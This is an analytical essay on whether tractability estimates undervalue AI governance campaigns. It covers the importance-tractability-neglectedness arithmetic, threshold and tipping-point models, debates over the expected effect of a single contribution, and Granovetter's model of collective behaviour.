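# Tractability Estimates for AI Governance Campaigns and Social Tipping Points

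## Tractability estimates and the argument that they undervalue campaigns

Tractability measures how much of a problem extra money or work would solve. Foundations, and people who choose where to donate or what to work on based on expected results, estimate it along with how bad the problem is and how much others already spend on it. These estimates are most common in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and arithmetic to look for the ways of giving that do the most good. They work best for problems like malaria, where a funder can count bednets and deaths. The same people also make them for political work, including campaigns for laws on artificial intelligence (AI), where they have much less to count.

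Some critics think such estimates are too low for politics. Laws and norms (rules of behaviour that people follow partly because they expect others to follow them and to approve) can stay the same for decades and then change within a year or two. The change may come at a threshold, which is a level of support, participation or spending at which the outcome flips. In that case, a campaign might get no visible results from its first ten million dollars and large results from the eleventh million, so studying the first ten million would not reveal the effect of spending more.

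### Three ratios that multiply to good done per dollar

The foundation Coefficient Giving created the usual method, and a careers charity set out its arithmetic in 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*. There are three ratios:

- Importance = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
- Tractability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
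- Neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

Multiplying these factors cancels the middle terms and leaves good done ÷ extra dollar. This is the marginal value of giving, meaning the expected good from the next unit of resources rather than the average unit.

Suppose a disease destroys 1 million years of healthy life annually, funders spend $10 million a year on it, and doubling that spending would remove a tenth of the harm. Importance is 10,000 healthy years per 1% of the problem solved. Tractability is 10% of the problem solved for a 100% increase in funding, or 0.1% for each 1%. Neglectedness is a 1% increase in funding for every extra $100,000. So an extra $100,000 solves 0.1% of the problem, which saves 1,000 healthy years at $100 each.

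The same calculation works for a political campaign if progress is measured as a change in the chance of success. 80,000 Hours scores a 10% chance of solving a whole problem the same as a certain 10% reduction. If the disease programme were instead a campaign for a law that would end all the harm, and the doubling raised the law's chance of passing by ten percentage points, the result would again be $100 per healthy year.

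Tractability is the hardest of the three factors to estimate because it is a forecast. When 80,000 Hours adopted the definition based on doubling resources, it suggested that each doubling would solve 10% to 100% of a problem where progress is easy and about 1% where it is slow.

### What "linear" can mean

People who complain about these estimates often call them linear, and the word covers at least three things.

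Constant returns is the empirical claim that each dollar buys the same amount of progress however much others have already spent. Kwa (2022), in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range*, gives the example of a pile of rubbish in a backyard, where the cost of hauling it away is roughly proportional to the amount hauled. For a problem like that, neglectedness hardly matters, so the share of the problem solved per dollar can replace separate estimates of tractability and neglectedness.

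Evaluators also tend to make a strictly linear estimate by dividing everything a programme has achieved by everything it has cost and applying that average to the next dollar.

The remaining sense is extrapolation from recent progress, which estimates the next dollar's return by dividing the latest change in results by the latest change in spending. The philosophers Côté and Steuwer (2022) call both methods "myopic marginalism" in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*.

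The average return on all spending so far, the return on the latest doubling and the return on the next doubling can differ widely. Suppose that a programme's first $1.25 million achieved nothing and that each of the three doublings since then removed a tenth of the original harm. At $10 million, the programme has removed an average of 3% of the original harm per million dollars, while the latest doubling removed 2% per million. If the pattern holds, the next doubling will remove 1% per million, so the average overestimates its return threefold and the latest doubling overestimates it twofold.

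If a campaign for a single law has spent $10 million without getting it passed, its average and recent returns are both zero, and they stay at zero until the law passes. Côté and Steuwer illustrate this with a farmer who has to clear boulders that take two people to lift. One worker alone lifts nothing, so a farmer who judges the next worker by that record never hires another, and the field is never cleared.

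### The standard framework assumes logarithmic returns

The framework itself makes neither mistake, at least on paper. 80,000 Hours holds that returns "most likely diminish logarithmically", meaning that each doubling of resources buys a similar amount of progress. An essay on the shapes that returns can take, *Concave and convex altruism*, shows how the three factors drop out of this assumption. Let S be the good done by solving the whole problem, R the resources spent so far, and T a constant for how readily the problem yields:

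total good = S × T × ln(R)

The good done by one more dollar is the slope of that curve:

marginal good = S × T × (1/R)

Defining neglectedness as 1/R gives the familiar product. The essay adds that this tidy result comes from choosing a logarithmic curve. The ratios cancel for any curve, but with a logarithmic one tractability is the same at every level of spending, so an estimator can guess it without knowing how far along the work is. In the disease example, the cost of a healthy year rises from about $69 at the start of the doubling to about $139 at the end, and the $100 is the average over the doubling.

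*The law of logarithmic returns* (Cotton-Barratt 2015) gives a reason to expect the good done in an area to grow with the logarithm of effort. Suppose the area has many separate problems whose difficulties range over several orders of magnitude, a problem's difficulty is unrelated to how much good solving it does, and people solve the easiest problems first. There are about as many problems of difficulty 10 to 100 as of difficulty 100 to 1,000, so solving the second group does about as much good as solving the first but takes ten times the effort. Each doubling of total effort then does a similar amount of good.

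Cotton-Barratt names lobbying for a range of related policy changes as an area of this kind. But he excludes areas where one success is far bigger than the next, because returns would jump around that success. The model therefore fits a group lobbying on forty minor bills well, but not a campaign for one treaty. However, a single threshold can also produce logarithmic returns if its location is uncertain by several orders of magnitude.

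So the complaint about linearity applies to evaluators who project past results onto the next dollar, not to the framework itself. The framework is open to a different objection, which is that a logarithmic curve has no jumps and its returns fall from the start. Broi's *Effective Altruism and Systemic Change* illustrates the problem with two donors. An ordinary programme does 1 unit of good if both donors fund it and 0.6 if only one does. A systemic programme does 2 units of good if both fund it and none if only one does. Donors who always choose the best opportunity for their own next dollar end up funding the ordinary programme, and do 1 unit of good when they could have done 2.

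### How far tractability can vary

If returns are logarithmic, tractability probably can't vary much. Kwa starts from a baseline problem with a 10% chance of solution for each doubling of resources. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, about a thousandfold increase, to reach the same 10%. Kwa thinks most solvable problems are easier than that, and gives a Mars colony as an example of a hard problem where a thousand times the resources would give much better odds. A problem ten times more tractable than the baseline would almost certainly be solved by a single doubling, and such problems are rarely also large and neglected. Most problems therefore lie within a factor of ten either side of the baseline, a 100-fold range overall. The 80,000 Hours scoring table allows for a 10,000-fold range.

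Kwa's exceptions are problems that have no solution even in theory, problems with no plan of attack, and problems that depart strongly from logarithmic returns in a way that makes the next doubling unusually poor. A campaign on the brink of a threshold would be the opposite of the last case, with an unusually good doubling ahead. A doubling can solve at most the whole problem, which is ten times Kwa's baseline. The gain per dollar can be far larger. If 1% more money would tip the outcome, that 1% buys the whole result, about 700 times the 0.14% it would buy on the baseline curve.

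Estimators often apply the 100-fold rule too broadly. The rule applies to problems, but donors fund approaches, and even unlimited spending on one approach may address only part of a problem. For example, a law that binds developers in one country does little about systems built and run elsewhere. An estimator who defines the problem as "risk from advanced AI" and then assumes that doubling the campaign budget would solve a normal share of it has not considered how much of that risk any law could remove.

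Badly drawn problem boundaries can distort estimates in a similar way. Suppose a clinic wants to vaccinate 100 people, and its problem is then redefined to include another 100,000 people in a war zone whom it cannot reach. Importance rises a thousandfold, neglectedness barely changes, and under the rule tractability falls by at most a factor of 100. The clinic now looks at least ten times more cost-effective, though its next dollar still buys the same injection. A subtler error is to define a problem broadly when measuring its importance but narrowly when counting the money already going into it, for instance by including all the harm AI might do but only the budgets of a few advocacy groups, leaving out civil servants and academics. 80,000 Hours warns that defining the problem differently for each factor will distort the result. For AI campaigns, such errors mostly raise the estimate, whereas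 critics of linearity complain that it is too low.

### AI governance campaigns

An AI governance campaign is an organised effort to change law or policy on AI through lobbying, electoral spending, public persuasion or protest. For years, most of this work happened out of public view, which Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* calls an "inside game". The activist essay *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* complains that almost no major AI safety organisation has tried coalition-building or protest, and that PauseAI was the only exception until recently. PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development, reports total resources of $600,000 since 2023 and 300 people at its largest protest, in London.

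The American elections of November 2026 drew far more money. Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* that the advocacy group was spending that sum to win over Republicans. Organisations with other main causes also joined in, including Food & Water Watch, whose petition *Congress: Sponsor the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* supports a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. The bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a cabinet-level department to police the industry, according to Barrett (2026) in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. On the other side, the political committee Leading the Future started with more than $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others. By mid-October, Hashim and Irwin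 (2026) wrote in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, committees that favour AI safety had also become major funders.

### The argument in four premises

The case that tractability estimates undervalue these campaigns runs as follows.

1. Norms and laws change by thresholds: for a long time little happens, and then a lot happens at once.
2. The estimates in use miss this, and so put too low a value on the next dollar.
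3. AI policy is near enough to a threshold for added effort to matter.
4. Crossing the threshold would be good, and the change would last.

If all four premises hold, an extra dollar for AI governance campaigns does more good than the estimates indicate. Côté and Steuwer come closest to a scholarly defence of the first half of the argument, though they wrote about harmful customs and foreign aid, not AI.

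Norms and laws can have different kinds of threshold. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) summarises the standard picture of norms, in which each adopter makes others more likely to adopt, so that beyond some level of adoption the norm spreads to nearly everyone. That level is a tipping point, a threshold beyond which change sustains itself. Côté and Steuwer cite footbinding in China, which lasted a thousand years and ended within a generation once a large enough minority had given it up. A vote in a legislature also has a threshold, but nothing has to spread after the bill passes. The premise requires AI regulation to have one of these two kinds of threshold, and it requires money to influence whoever counts toward it, whether legislators, voters or companies that comply. Özden (2024) notes in *Social tipping points are probably overrated* that activists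 like the idea of tipping points partly because it keeps morale up, so its popularity among them is weak evidence that it is right.

The argument that tractability estimates undervalue campaigns holds only if donors rely on calculations that leave out the jump in returns at a tipping point, and if this omission lowers the estimates rather than just making them noisier. Côté and Steuwer's criticism clearly applies to evaluators who go by past results, since any programme below the tipping scale looks worthless by that test, however good it would be at full scale. An estimator who follows 80,000 Hours and estimates the probability of winning may already have accounted for the threshold. Broi, who sides with the critics, adds that when nobody knows where a threshold lies, the expected return on each further dollar may diminish anyway, in which case modelling returns as a smooth curve is not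 a mistake.

A threshold counts as near only if donors could add enough money or effort to reach it. For some problems the distance is clear. A comment under Kwa's post points out that when COVID emerged, anyone could see that raising spending from $1 million to $2 million would not produce and distribute a vaccine, while raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion would make an appreciable difference. Political change has no comparable cost estimates. Côté and Steuwer concede that for a norm, all anyone knows in advance is that the required number of defectors lies between one and everybody. Opponents can also move the threshold by spending. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI companies, executives and investors gave over $180 million to industry-affiliated political groups before the 2026 elections. If the threshold is out of reach, its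 existence counts against the campaign, because the next dollar then buys less than even a modest average would suggest.

The law has to do more good than harm, which people who want AI regulation may be too quick to assume. Another comment under Kwa's post cites the grantmaker Luke Muehlhauser as saying that almost all the AI governance interventions he looks into are as likely to be net negative as net positive. The law also has to last. A later Congress can repeal it, regulators can decline to enforce it, and if it is a state law, a federal law or order on the same subject can displace it (preemption). A norm past its tipping point has some protection because the people who follow it now expect others to do the same, but a statute that passed narrowly may have very little. An estimate of the statute's value has to allow for the chance that it lasts only a few years.

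## The expected value of a contribution when success needs a threshold

Suppose a law passes once a campaign's total spending reaches a threshold, and spending less has no effect. Passing the law is worth V, and nobody knows the threshold. The campaign has already spent R without success, and a donor is deciding whether to add x. The donor's money changes the outcome only if the threshold lies between R and R + x.

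Let F(s) be the probability, judged before the campaign began, that the threshold lies at or below s. At that point the probability of a threshold between R and R + x was F(R + x) − F(R). The campaign has since spent R and failed, which rules out every threshold up to R, so the donor has to divide by the probability of the cases that remain, 1 − F(R). The contribution is therefore worth:

V × [F(R + x) − F(R)] / [1 − F(R)]

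In this formula, the value of a donor's next dollar depends on how likely the threshold is to lie just above current spending. The existence of a threshold doesn't by itself make that dollar especially valuable. The probabilities for all possible stretches of spending add up to at most 1, so if some dollars have better odds than the average dollar, others have worse.

### One campaign, three guesses about the threshold

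Take a campaign that has spent $10 million and a donor with $1 million to add. The natural linear estimate is the average-cost rule, which divides the contribution by the expected total cost of winning. An evaluator who expects the law to cost $200 million in all would credit each million with 1/200 of it, or 0.5%. Here is how that rule compares with the formula under three different beliefs about the threshold:

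| Where the threshold may lie | Chance that the next $1m crosses it | Average-cost rule |
|---|---|---|
| $10m to $1bn, log-uniform | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| $10m to $30m, uniform | 5% | 5% |
| $400m to $600m, uniform | 0% | 0.2% |

"Log-uniform" means that each doubling of spending within the range is equally likely to contain the threshold. The chance that the next million reaches the threshold is then ln(11/10) ÷ ln(1,000/10), or 2.1%. The threshold is as likely to be below $100 million as above it, but the expensive possibilities raise the expected total cost to about $215 million. They have much less effect on the chance for the next million. If the top of the range were $100 billion instead of $1 billion, that chance would only halve, to 1.0%, while the average-cost rule would give less than 0.01%. So for a threshold of this kind, the rule undervalues early contributions most when people know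 least about the cost.

The rule happens to match the true chance for the $10 million to $30 million range because of the numbers chosen. With an upper limit of $20 million, the rule gives 6.7%, but the true chance is 10%. With an upper limit of $50 million, it gives 3.3%, but the true chance is 2.5%. The result also depends on what the evaluator counts as cost. In the $10 million to $30 million case, the expected remaining cost is $10 million, and an evaluator who divides by that gets 10%, twice the true chance.

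If the threshold lies between $400 million and $600 million, the next million achieves nothing by itself, and the average-cost rule overvalues it.

In all three cases the law passes suddenly after a long period without results, so an observer who knows only that laws tend to pass this way can't tell whether the linear estimate is too high or too low.

Failure also lowers the odds of success. If the log-uniform campaign reaches $100 million without a win, the next million has a 0.43% chance, down from 2.1% for the first extra million. Some laws won't pass however much a campaign spends. If the donor had initially thought there was a 50% chance that the law was unwinnable, the first extra million would have had a 1.0% chance of winning. After $100 million without a win, the donor should put the probability that the law is unwinnable at two in three, and the chance for the next million at 0.14%.

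This assumes that spending accumulates, which is doubtful in politics. The effect of last year's advertising may have worn off, and a new legislature may need persuading from scratch. In that case R is smaller than it appears from the campaign's accounts, and the past failure is weaker evidence that the threshold is high. The donor then needs to estimate the cost of a single sustained push.

### Ignorance about the threshold gives logarithmic returns

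Cotton-Barratt derived the log-uniform case from a general argument about problems of unknown difficulty, and suggested that political lobbying for systemic change might be one of them. His test for deep uncertainty is roughly that no tenfold range of costs holds more than 30% of the probability. A person that unsure will have a fairly smooth and spread-out curve of beliefs when the costs are on a logarithmic scale. Over its middle stretch the curve is close to flat, which makes the threshold roughly log-uniform there. (By this test the range from $10 million to $1 billion is already too narrow, since each tenfold half of it holds 50%.)

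If x is the lowest plausible cost and y the highest, the chance of success by the time spending reaches z is:

ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

In the table's log-uniform case, each doubling adds 15 percentage points to the probability of success. So in this case, a sharp threshold at an unknown level produces the same logarithmic curve as the standard framework.

After spending z without success, the chance of success per extra dollar is 1 ÷ [z × ln(y/z)], where y is the highest plausible cost. An alternative model has no highest plausible cost and uses a Pareto distribution, which has a long tail of very expensive possibilities. It gives α ÷ z, where a higher α means a thinner tail. In both models, the chance per dollar falls as spending grows for most of the range. In the first model, however, it rises again near the top. If a campaign is sure to win by $1 billion, the rise begins at about $370 million.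 This rise comes entirely from the assumed cost ceiling, and few campaigns can be sure that they have one.

In a field with many separate problems, successes arrive one after another, so people would observe the logarithmic curve. With a single law, the curve describes only what a donor should expect beforehand, and the record will be a flat line with at most one jump. Cotton-Barratt found that the pattern for fields doesn't depend much on the order in which people solve the problems. In one of his simulations, a field has 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the last, and workers divide their effort evenly among those still open. The return on further effort after 1,000 units is about a quarter of the return after 200, while a logarithmic curve would make it a fifth. The fit gets worse as the field runs out of problems. Between 1,000 and 2,000 units, the return falls by a factor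 of 1.4 instead of 2.

Cotton-Barratt later described the logarithmic model, in a comment on Kwa's *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, as "essentially an ignorance prior", meaning a starting belief for someone who knows nothing about how the problem works. Anyone who knows more should depart from it. For the COVID vaccine, for example, $2 million was plainly too little. Campaigns often have known minimum costs too. A ballot measure needs a fixed number of signatures to reach the ballot, so a campaign that can pay to collect only half of them has no chance of winning that year. But Cotton-Barratt added that early work can still have some value by attracting later money.

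His earlier work breaks tractability into parts, which makes it easier to see what critics of linear estimates would have to show. Cotton-Barratt writes it as:

tractability = θ × p / ln(y/z)

Here p is the chance that spending up to y would solve the problem, z is the spending so far, and θ is an adjustment for whether success is plausible at the current level. The logarithm limits the effect of an error in y, so raising y from 100 to 10,000 times z only halves the result. It does not limit the effect of an error in θ, which is close to zero for a campaign that is obviously far from winning and can be well above 1 for one that is nearly there. Anyone who argues that tractability estimates undervalue AI campaigns because of a tipping point has to show why θ would be above 1 for those campaigns now.

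### Increasing returns and the size of the donor

If the threshold probably lies near a particular sum, the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve as spending grows, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again. On the lower part of the curve, each dollar spent makes the next one more valuable. The usual advice to prefer neglected problems assumes diminishing returns, so it may not apply there.

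Feng, in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that most real returns have this S shape and gives three causes. Some interventions, including AI safety laws, work better as more people adopt them. Others, such as passing legislation, need a large outlay before they produce any benefit, and people get better at the work with practice. Feng's main example is solar power. Investors put $386 billion into renewable energy in the first half of 2025, most of it into solar, yet solar supplies only about 7% of the world's electricity, and Feng thinks its steep phase has only begun. Feng places alternative proteins (plant-based and cultivated meat) even earlier on the curve, despite more than $2 billion of public funding.

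The solar example is a persuasive case against using neglectedness on its own, since a crowded field can still have increasing returns. It is weaker evidence about laws, because solar developers can watch costs fall as they build more, which gives them some idea of where they are on the curve. A campaign that hasn't yet won has no comparable measure. Alternative proteins have received billions of dollars without reaching the steep part of the curve, and a campaign could likewise stay on the flat part for longer than its donors can fund it.

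*A cause can be too neglected* discusses start-up costs, using examples from animal welfare such as baitfish and rodents fed to pet snakes. When almost nobody works on a problem, the first people to do so have to gather the basic knowledge, train staff without help from experienced colleagues, and persuade funders who have never heard of the problem. To account for this, a commenter suggests changing the framework so that estimators measure what an investment of the size they are considering would do, instead of what one extra dollar would do.

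For a large funder this can reverse the decision. Suppose the threshold lies between $400 million and $600 million and a foundation is willing to fund the programme until it succeeds. The foundation's first million would achieve nothing by itself, but the whole programme is certain to succeed and would cost another $490 million on average, so each million buys about 0.2% of V. The average-cost rule gave the same figure, so it is a good guide when someone will fund the programme to the end, though a poor one for judging the next million alone.

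Judging a programme by its first dollar can also make it look too good. In the log-uniform case, the first million has a 2.1% chance of success, while a programme funded to the end averages 0.5% per million, because much of the money goes on the cases where winning is very expensive. The foundation would get more per dollar by planning to stop if total spending reached $100 million. It would then pay about $60 million on average for an even chance of success, or 0.8% per million. The same plan would achieve nothing if the threshold lay above $400 million.

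A small donor can't choose the size of the programme, so the value of a small gift depends on what other people will do. *Against neglectedness* discusses problems that yield nearly all their value on completion, such as eradicating a disease, and argues that every contribution to such a problem is worth the same, since someone has to do the hard parts as well as the easy ones. That's a reasonable way to share the credit if the work will be finished. But if the threshold is $400 million and the money runs out at $300 million, every contribution achieves almost nothing.

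### Whether one contribution has the average effect

Moral philosophers have long disputed a very similar calculation, mostly using the example of buying chicken. Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, want to say that people should not buy factory-farmed chicken, but a single purchase seems to make no difference to how many chickens a farm raises.

Kagan (2011) argues in *Do I Make a Difference?* that a small chance of a large effect makes up for the high chance that a single contribution changes nothing. Suppose a butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever 25 have sold. Most purchases change nothing, but a shopper who doesn't know the day's sales has a 1 in 25 chance of causing an order for 25 chickens, which is an expected effect of one chicken. Strictly, whether a purchase makes a difference depends on the day's total. If 67 people each buy a chicken, none of their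 purchases makes a difference, because the butcher would also have ordered two crates after 66 sales. The expected effect is one chicken for any crate size T, because the shopper has a 1 in T chance of affecting T chickens.

The expected effect of a contribution often differs from the average effect, so donors to campaigns can't simply ignore thresholds and use the average. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, shows why with the example of Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts each month and has always sold between 14,000 and 16,000. If sales ever passed 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. A customer's purchase could therefore trigger 5,000 extra shirts. For its expected effect to equal one shirt, the purchase would need a 1 in 5,000 chance of taking sales past 18,000, but given Richard's sales history, the chance is far smaller. Budolfson argues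 that food supply chains contain many buffers like this, such as unsold meat that shops pass on to makers of dog food. He thinks the chance of triggering an effect depends mainly on the expected distance between current behaviour and the tipping point.

Kagan had already accepted part of this. He imagines a shopper who is given proof that exactly 66 other people will buy chickens that day and that the butcher orders in multiples of 25. The shopper then knows that one more purchase will make no difference, and Kagan agrees that the argument from expected effects no longer applies. So the two mainly disagree about how much real shoppers know.

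In *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, Hedden thinks that a shopper who knows buffers exist still knows almost nothing about where the thresholds are, because a buffer moves a threshold without removing it. Hedden adds that small losses can have delayed effects. A rancher may keep the same herd through a bad year and then have less money to invest the year after. Learning where the thresholds are would usually lower the expected effect of a purchase, because most purchases are nowhere near one, but it would raise the expected effect enormously in the rare case where a purchase is right at a threshold.

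The same thing happens when donors learn more about a campaign. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from $10 million to $30 million, and the campaign already has $10 million, the next million has a 5% chance of reaching it. If donors to many such campaigns could find out the exact thresholds, 5% would learn that the next million was enough to pass the law, and the rest that it would achieve nothing by itself. The average chance would still be 5%. Donors who investigate campaigns closely should therefore expect most of them to look worse than before, but they should still investigate, because they can then move their money to the few that look much better.

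Isaacs, Lerner and Russell (2022), in *Counting Your Chickens*, accept that Kagan's rule isn't true in general, but use data to argue that it is roughly true for chickens. They cite an estimate that a million extra purchases lead farms to raise about 760,000 more birds, an average of 0.76 birds per purchase. One purchase can therefore have a negligible expected effect only if others have an above-average one, and an ordinary shopper has little reason to think their own purchase is among the weakest.

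Their other argument concerns uncertainty about total sales. Suppose a shopper's best guess for American consumption in a year is 9.6 billion chickens, with a standard deviation of 10 million. Even if production responds to demand in large, irregular jumps, the shopper has no idea how close total sales are to the next jump, so the jumps average out. Isaacs and colleagues calculate an expected effect of at least 0.68 birds per purchase. The argument does not apply to the T-shirt case because the customer's uncertainty about Richard's sales is small compared with the distance to his threshold.

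The dispute isn't over. Norcross, whose version of Kagan's argument Budolfson attacks, maintains that the critics' objections fail, while Aylsworth and Pham (2020), in *Consequentialism, Collective Action, and Causal Impotence*, side with the critics. But the two sides agree more than the tone of the debate suggests on the point that matters for campaigns. The average is a good guide when people's uncertainty about their position is wide compared with the gaps between thresholds, and a bad guide when they know they are far from a threshold.

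Expected effects are easier to estimate for chicken purchases than for campaigns to pass laws. A butcher who sells 25 chickens orders about 25 more, so the size of the effect matches the number of purchases needed to cause it. No similar mechanism in politics keeps the value of a law proportional to the cost of passing it. A shopper also faces many thresholds, so the next one can't be very far away, whereas a campaign for one law may have a single threshold that is very far away. Finally, Isaacs and colleagues start from a measured response to large changes in demand, but nobody has a figure like 0.76 for the effect of large increases in spending on AI campaigns.

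Campaigners also know more than shoppers do about how close they are to the threshold. Hedden thinks voting differs from buying chicken for this reason, since polls show citizens roughly how close an election is. Lobbyists can similarly count likely votes on a bill. If a donor knows that a bill is forty votes short, they can't justify assuming the next dollar will have an average effect by saying they don't know how close the threshold is.

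Another reply to Budolfson is more useful to donors than to shoppers. *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) considers how many people would have to change their behaviour to get through the buffers. If that is more people than could ever be persuaded, the group has no more reason to act than the individual does. For a campaign, this means comparing the likely threshold with the total that all sympathetic donors could raise. If the total would fall short, the campaign is a bad investment for the group as well as for each member. If it would be enough, each donor should estimate the value of the whole programme and then find out whether the others will pay.

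### When the law would have passed anyway

The formula so far counts the full value of the law as the donor's impact whenever the donor's money takes the campaign over the threshold. This overstates the donor's impact if other people's money would have done the same a month later. *Inefficacy, pre-emption and structural injustice* describes this as a separate way for an act to make no difference, in which someone else would have done something similar if the first person hadn't acted.

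Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, replaces the chance of success with the time gained. If a problem would be solved in year n, and people are spending R(n) on it in that year, an extra dollar brings the solution forward by 1/R(n) years. The donor multiplies this by the benefit of having the solution a year sooner, and averages over the possible years. For quick estimates he simplifies the result to:

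value per dollar = B × p / [R(0) × ln(y/z)]

B is the annual benefit of a solution, R(0) is current annual spending, and the other symbols mean the same as before. His example is nuclear fusion, with $5 billion of spending a year, a benefit of $1,000 billion a year, and a 50% chance of success by the time total spending has grown a hundredfold. This gives about $22 of benefit for each dollar.

The correction can be large for a campaign. With the same uniform range from $10 million to $30 million, suppose that other donors give $10 million a year and will continue until the law passes. They will win within two years whatever the new donor does. An extra $1 million brings the date forward by about a tenth of a year, or five weeks. If the law would do good for 20 years, the uncorrected formula values the contribution at 5% of 20 years' benefits, or one year's benefits, which is ten times the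 corrected value.

With a deadline, a decisive contribution is again worth the full value of the law, but the donor should look at a different stretch of spending. Suppose that the law is useless unless it passes by a certain date, and that other donors will have taken total spending to S by then. A contribution of x matters only if the threshold lies between S and S + x. In the log-uniform case, if the others will reach $100 million before the deadline, an extra million has a 0.2% chance of being decisive, compared with 2.1% if nobody else gave anything. Some AI laws probably do have such deadlines, because rules about how to develop a system are worth much less after companies have built and released it. For those laws, a donor needs to forecast how much the campaign will have spent by the deadline, because today's distance from the threshold could be misleading.

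These calculations assume that other funders don't react. Cotton-Barratt notes that an early grant may lead them to give more, by showing that a problem deserves money, or less, because the best opportunities have gone. He also counts a smaller benefit from earlier success, which frees the money that would have completed the job. He thinks including this benefit would rarely change the answer by more than a factor of two for problems worth funding.

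### When opponents spend too

A campaign to regulate an industry often provokes opponents into spending money to stop it, while fusion research usually doesn't. Suppose each dollar from the donor leads opponents to spend an extra c dollars, and a dollar is equally effective on either side. Then x dollars from the donor move the campaign forward by only (1 − c)x. In the log-uniform case, if opponents match half of the extra million, the chance that it makes the difference falls from 2.1% to 1.1%. If they match all of it, the chance is zero. If they spend more than the donor adds, the campaign ends up further from its goal than before.

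Opponents also spend money for their own reasons, so a donor can't judge the campaign's position from one side's spending. *Against neglectedness* points to climate activists who campaign for nuclear power and others who campaign against it. Even if their efforts cancelled out, the 80,000 Hours framework would count both towards the resources already devoted to climate change, and the problem would look less neglected. For a contested law, R should be closer to the net effort in its favour. That figure can fall, so a campaign close to its threshold one year can be well short of it the next.

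Being close to a threshold makes money more valuable to both sides. If another $1 million would probably pass a bill, $1 million would probably also stop it, and opponents who see this have a strong reason to spend it. A donor who estimates the odds while holding the opposition's budget fixed will therefore tend to be most wrong about the campaigns that look best. The exception is a campaign that opponents haven't noticed or can't answer in time.

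A contribution can also backfire without any organised opposition, by producing a badly written law or by turning a party against the whole subject. If it has a probability q of causing harm worth H, the donor has to subtract q × H from its value. With the 5% chance of success from the uniform case, a 1% risk of a setback as large as the law's benefit would lower the contribution's value by a fifth, and a 5% risk would cancel it. Muehlhauser's reported view is that most AI governance interventions are about as likely to do harm as good. If the harms are as large as the benefits, many of these interventions would have an expected value near zero. A nearby threshold would make their results more dramatic but would not raise their expected value.

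## Threshold models of collective behaviour and hidden preferences

So far the threshold has been an unknown sum of money. But money can get laws passed only by changing what people do, and people often wait to see what others do before they act. The sociologist Mark Granovetter built the standard model of this behaviour. In his model, one extra participant can make an enormous difference, which supports the case that linear estimates undervalue campaigns. The model also explains why it is so hard to predict when one more participant will have that effect.

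### A crowd of 100

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) examines choices between two options whose costs and benefits depend on how many others choose each one. Its running example is a riot, where the police are less likely to catch any one rioter if the crowd is large. Each person has a threshold, the share of the group they would have to see join before joining too. Instigators have a threshold of zero and will riot alone, while people with a threshold of 100% never join. Granovetter thought the model would also fit strikes, voting, migration and leaving a boring lecture.

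Suppose 100 people are standing in a square, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 joins in, then the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If someone with threshold 2 takes the place of the person with threshold 1, nobody follows the instigator. Granovetter imagines newspapers describing a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

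In the second crowd, persuading one more person to break a window would set off the other 98. An evaluator who judged by results so far would see one instigator and one broken window, and expect the next recruit to add about one more broken window.

The general rule is short. Let F(r) be the share of the group whose personal thresholds are at or below r. If a share r(t) is taking part in one round, the share in the next round is:

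r(t + 1) = F[r(t)]

If 60% are rioting now, for example, the next round will include everyone with a threshold of 60% or less. Participation stops changing when F(r) = r. On a graph of F against r, these equilibria are where the curve meets the diagonal. If nobody is rioting at first, participation climbs until the curve first drops below the diagonal, because beyond that point fewer people are willing to take part than are already taking part.

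The outcome therefore depends on the whole distribution of thresholds, and the average can be a poor guide to it. Granovetter shows this with 100 people whose thresholds follow a normal distribution with a mean of 25. As the standard deviation rises from zero to about 12.2, the number of rioters rises slowly to about six. Just above 12.2, it jumps to nearly 100 because the low crossing point, where the process had been stopping, has disappeared. Granovetter could find no obvious sociological reason for the jump. The change in the crowd would be so slight that nobody looking for the cause of the riot would think of it.

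Luck can matter just as much. Suppose a city's population has evenly spread thresholds, like the first crowd, and each gathering is a random sample of 100 people. The sample has a 37% chance of containing no instigator, and a further 14% chance of containing exactly one instigator but nobody with a threshold of 1. So about half of all gatherings end with at most one rioter, even though the city's population is the same each time. If campaigns work like this, comparing one that succeeded with one that failed gives only weak evidence of which had the better strategy.

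### Mistakes make large groups more predictable

In Granovetter's model, people always follow their thresholds. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, tested what happens when people sometimes act against them. They simulated crowds of 100 drawn from the population at Granovetter's critical point, with a mean threshold of 25 and a standard deviation of 12.2. When everyone followed their threshold, a quarter of the crowds reached nearly full participation and the rest stalled. When people had, on average, about a 3% chance of acting against their threshold, almost all the crowds reached full participation within 25 rounds.

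In a large group, someone will usually join by mistake when a gap in the thresholds would otherwise have stopped the cascade, and others can then follow. Groups of 1,000 reached full participation within ten rounds. Groups of ten were only slightly more predictable with mistakes than without them. Mistakes could also start a cascade in groups with too few instigators, and they made the outcome in those groups harder to predict.

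Macy and Evtushenko conclude that organisers of a small group should make sure the instigators turn up, while organisers of a large one should raise the general level of enthusiasm and wait. This partly restores the importance of average support, at least for mass opinion, and favours steady persuasion over searching for one decisive recruit. A legislative committee is closer to the small group, so who sits on it may matter more than the average view of its members.

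### Tipping points, fast growth and outside shocks

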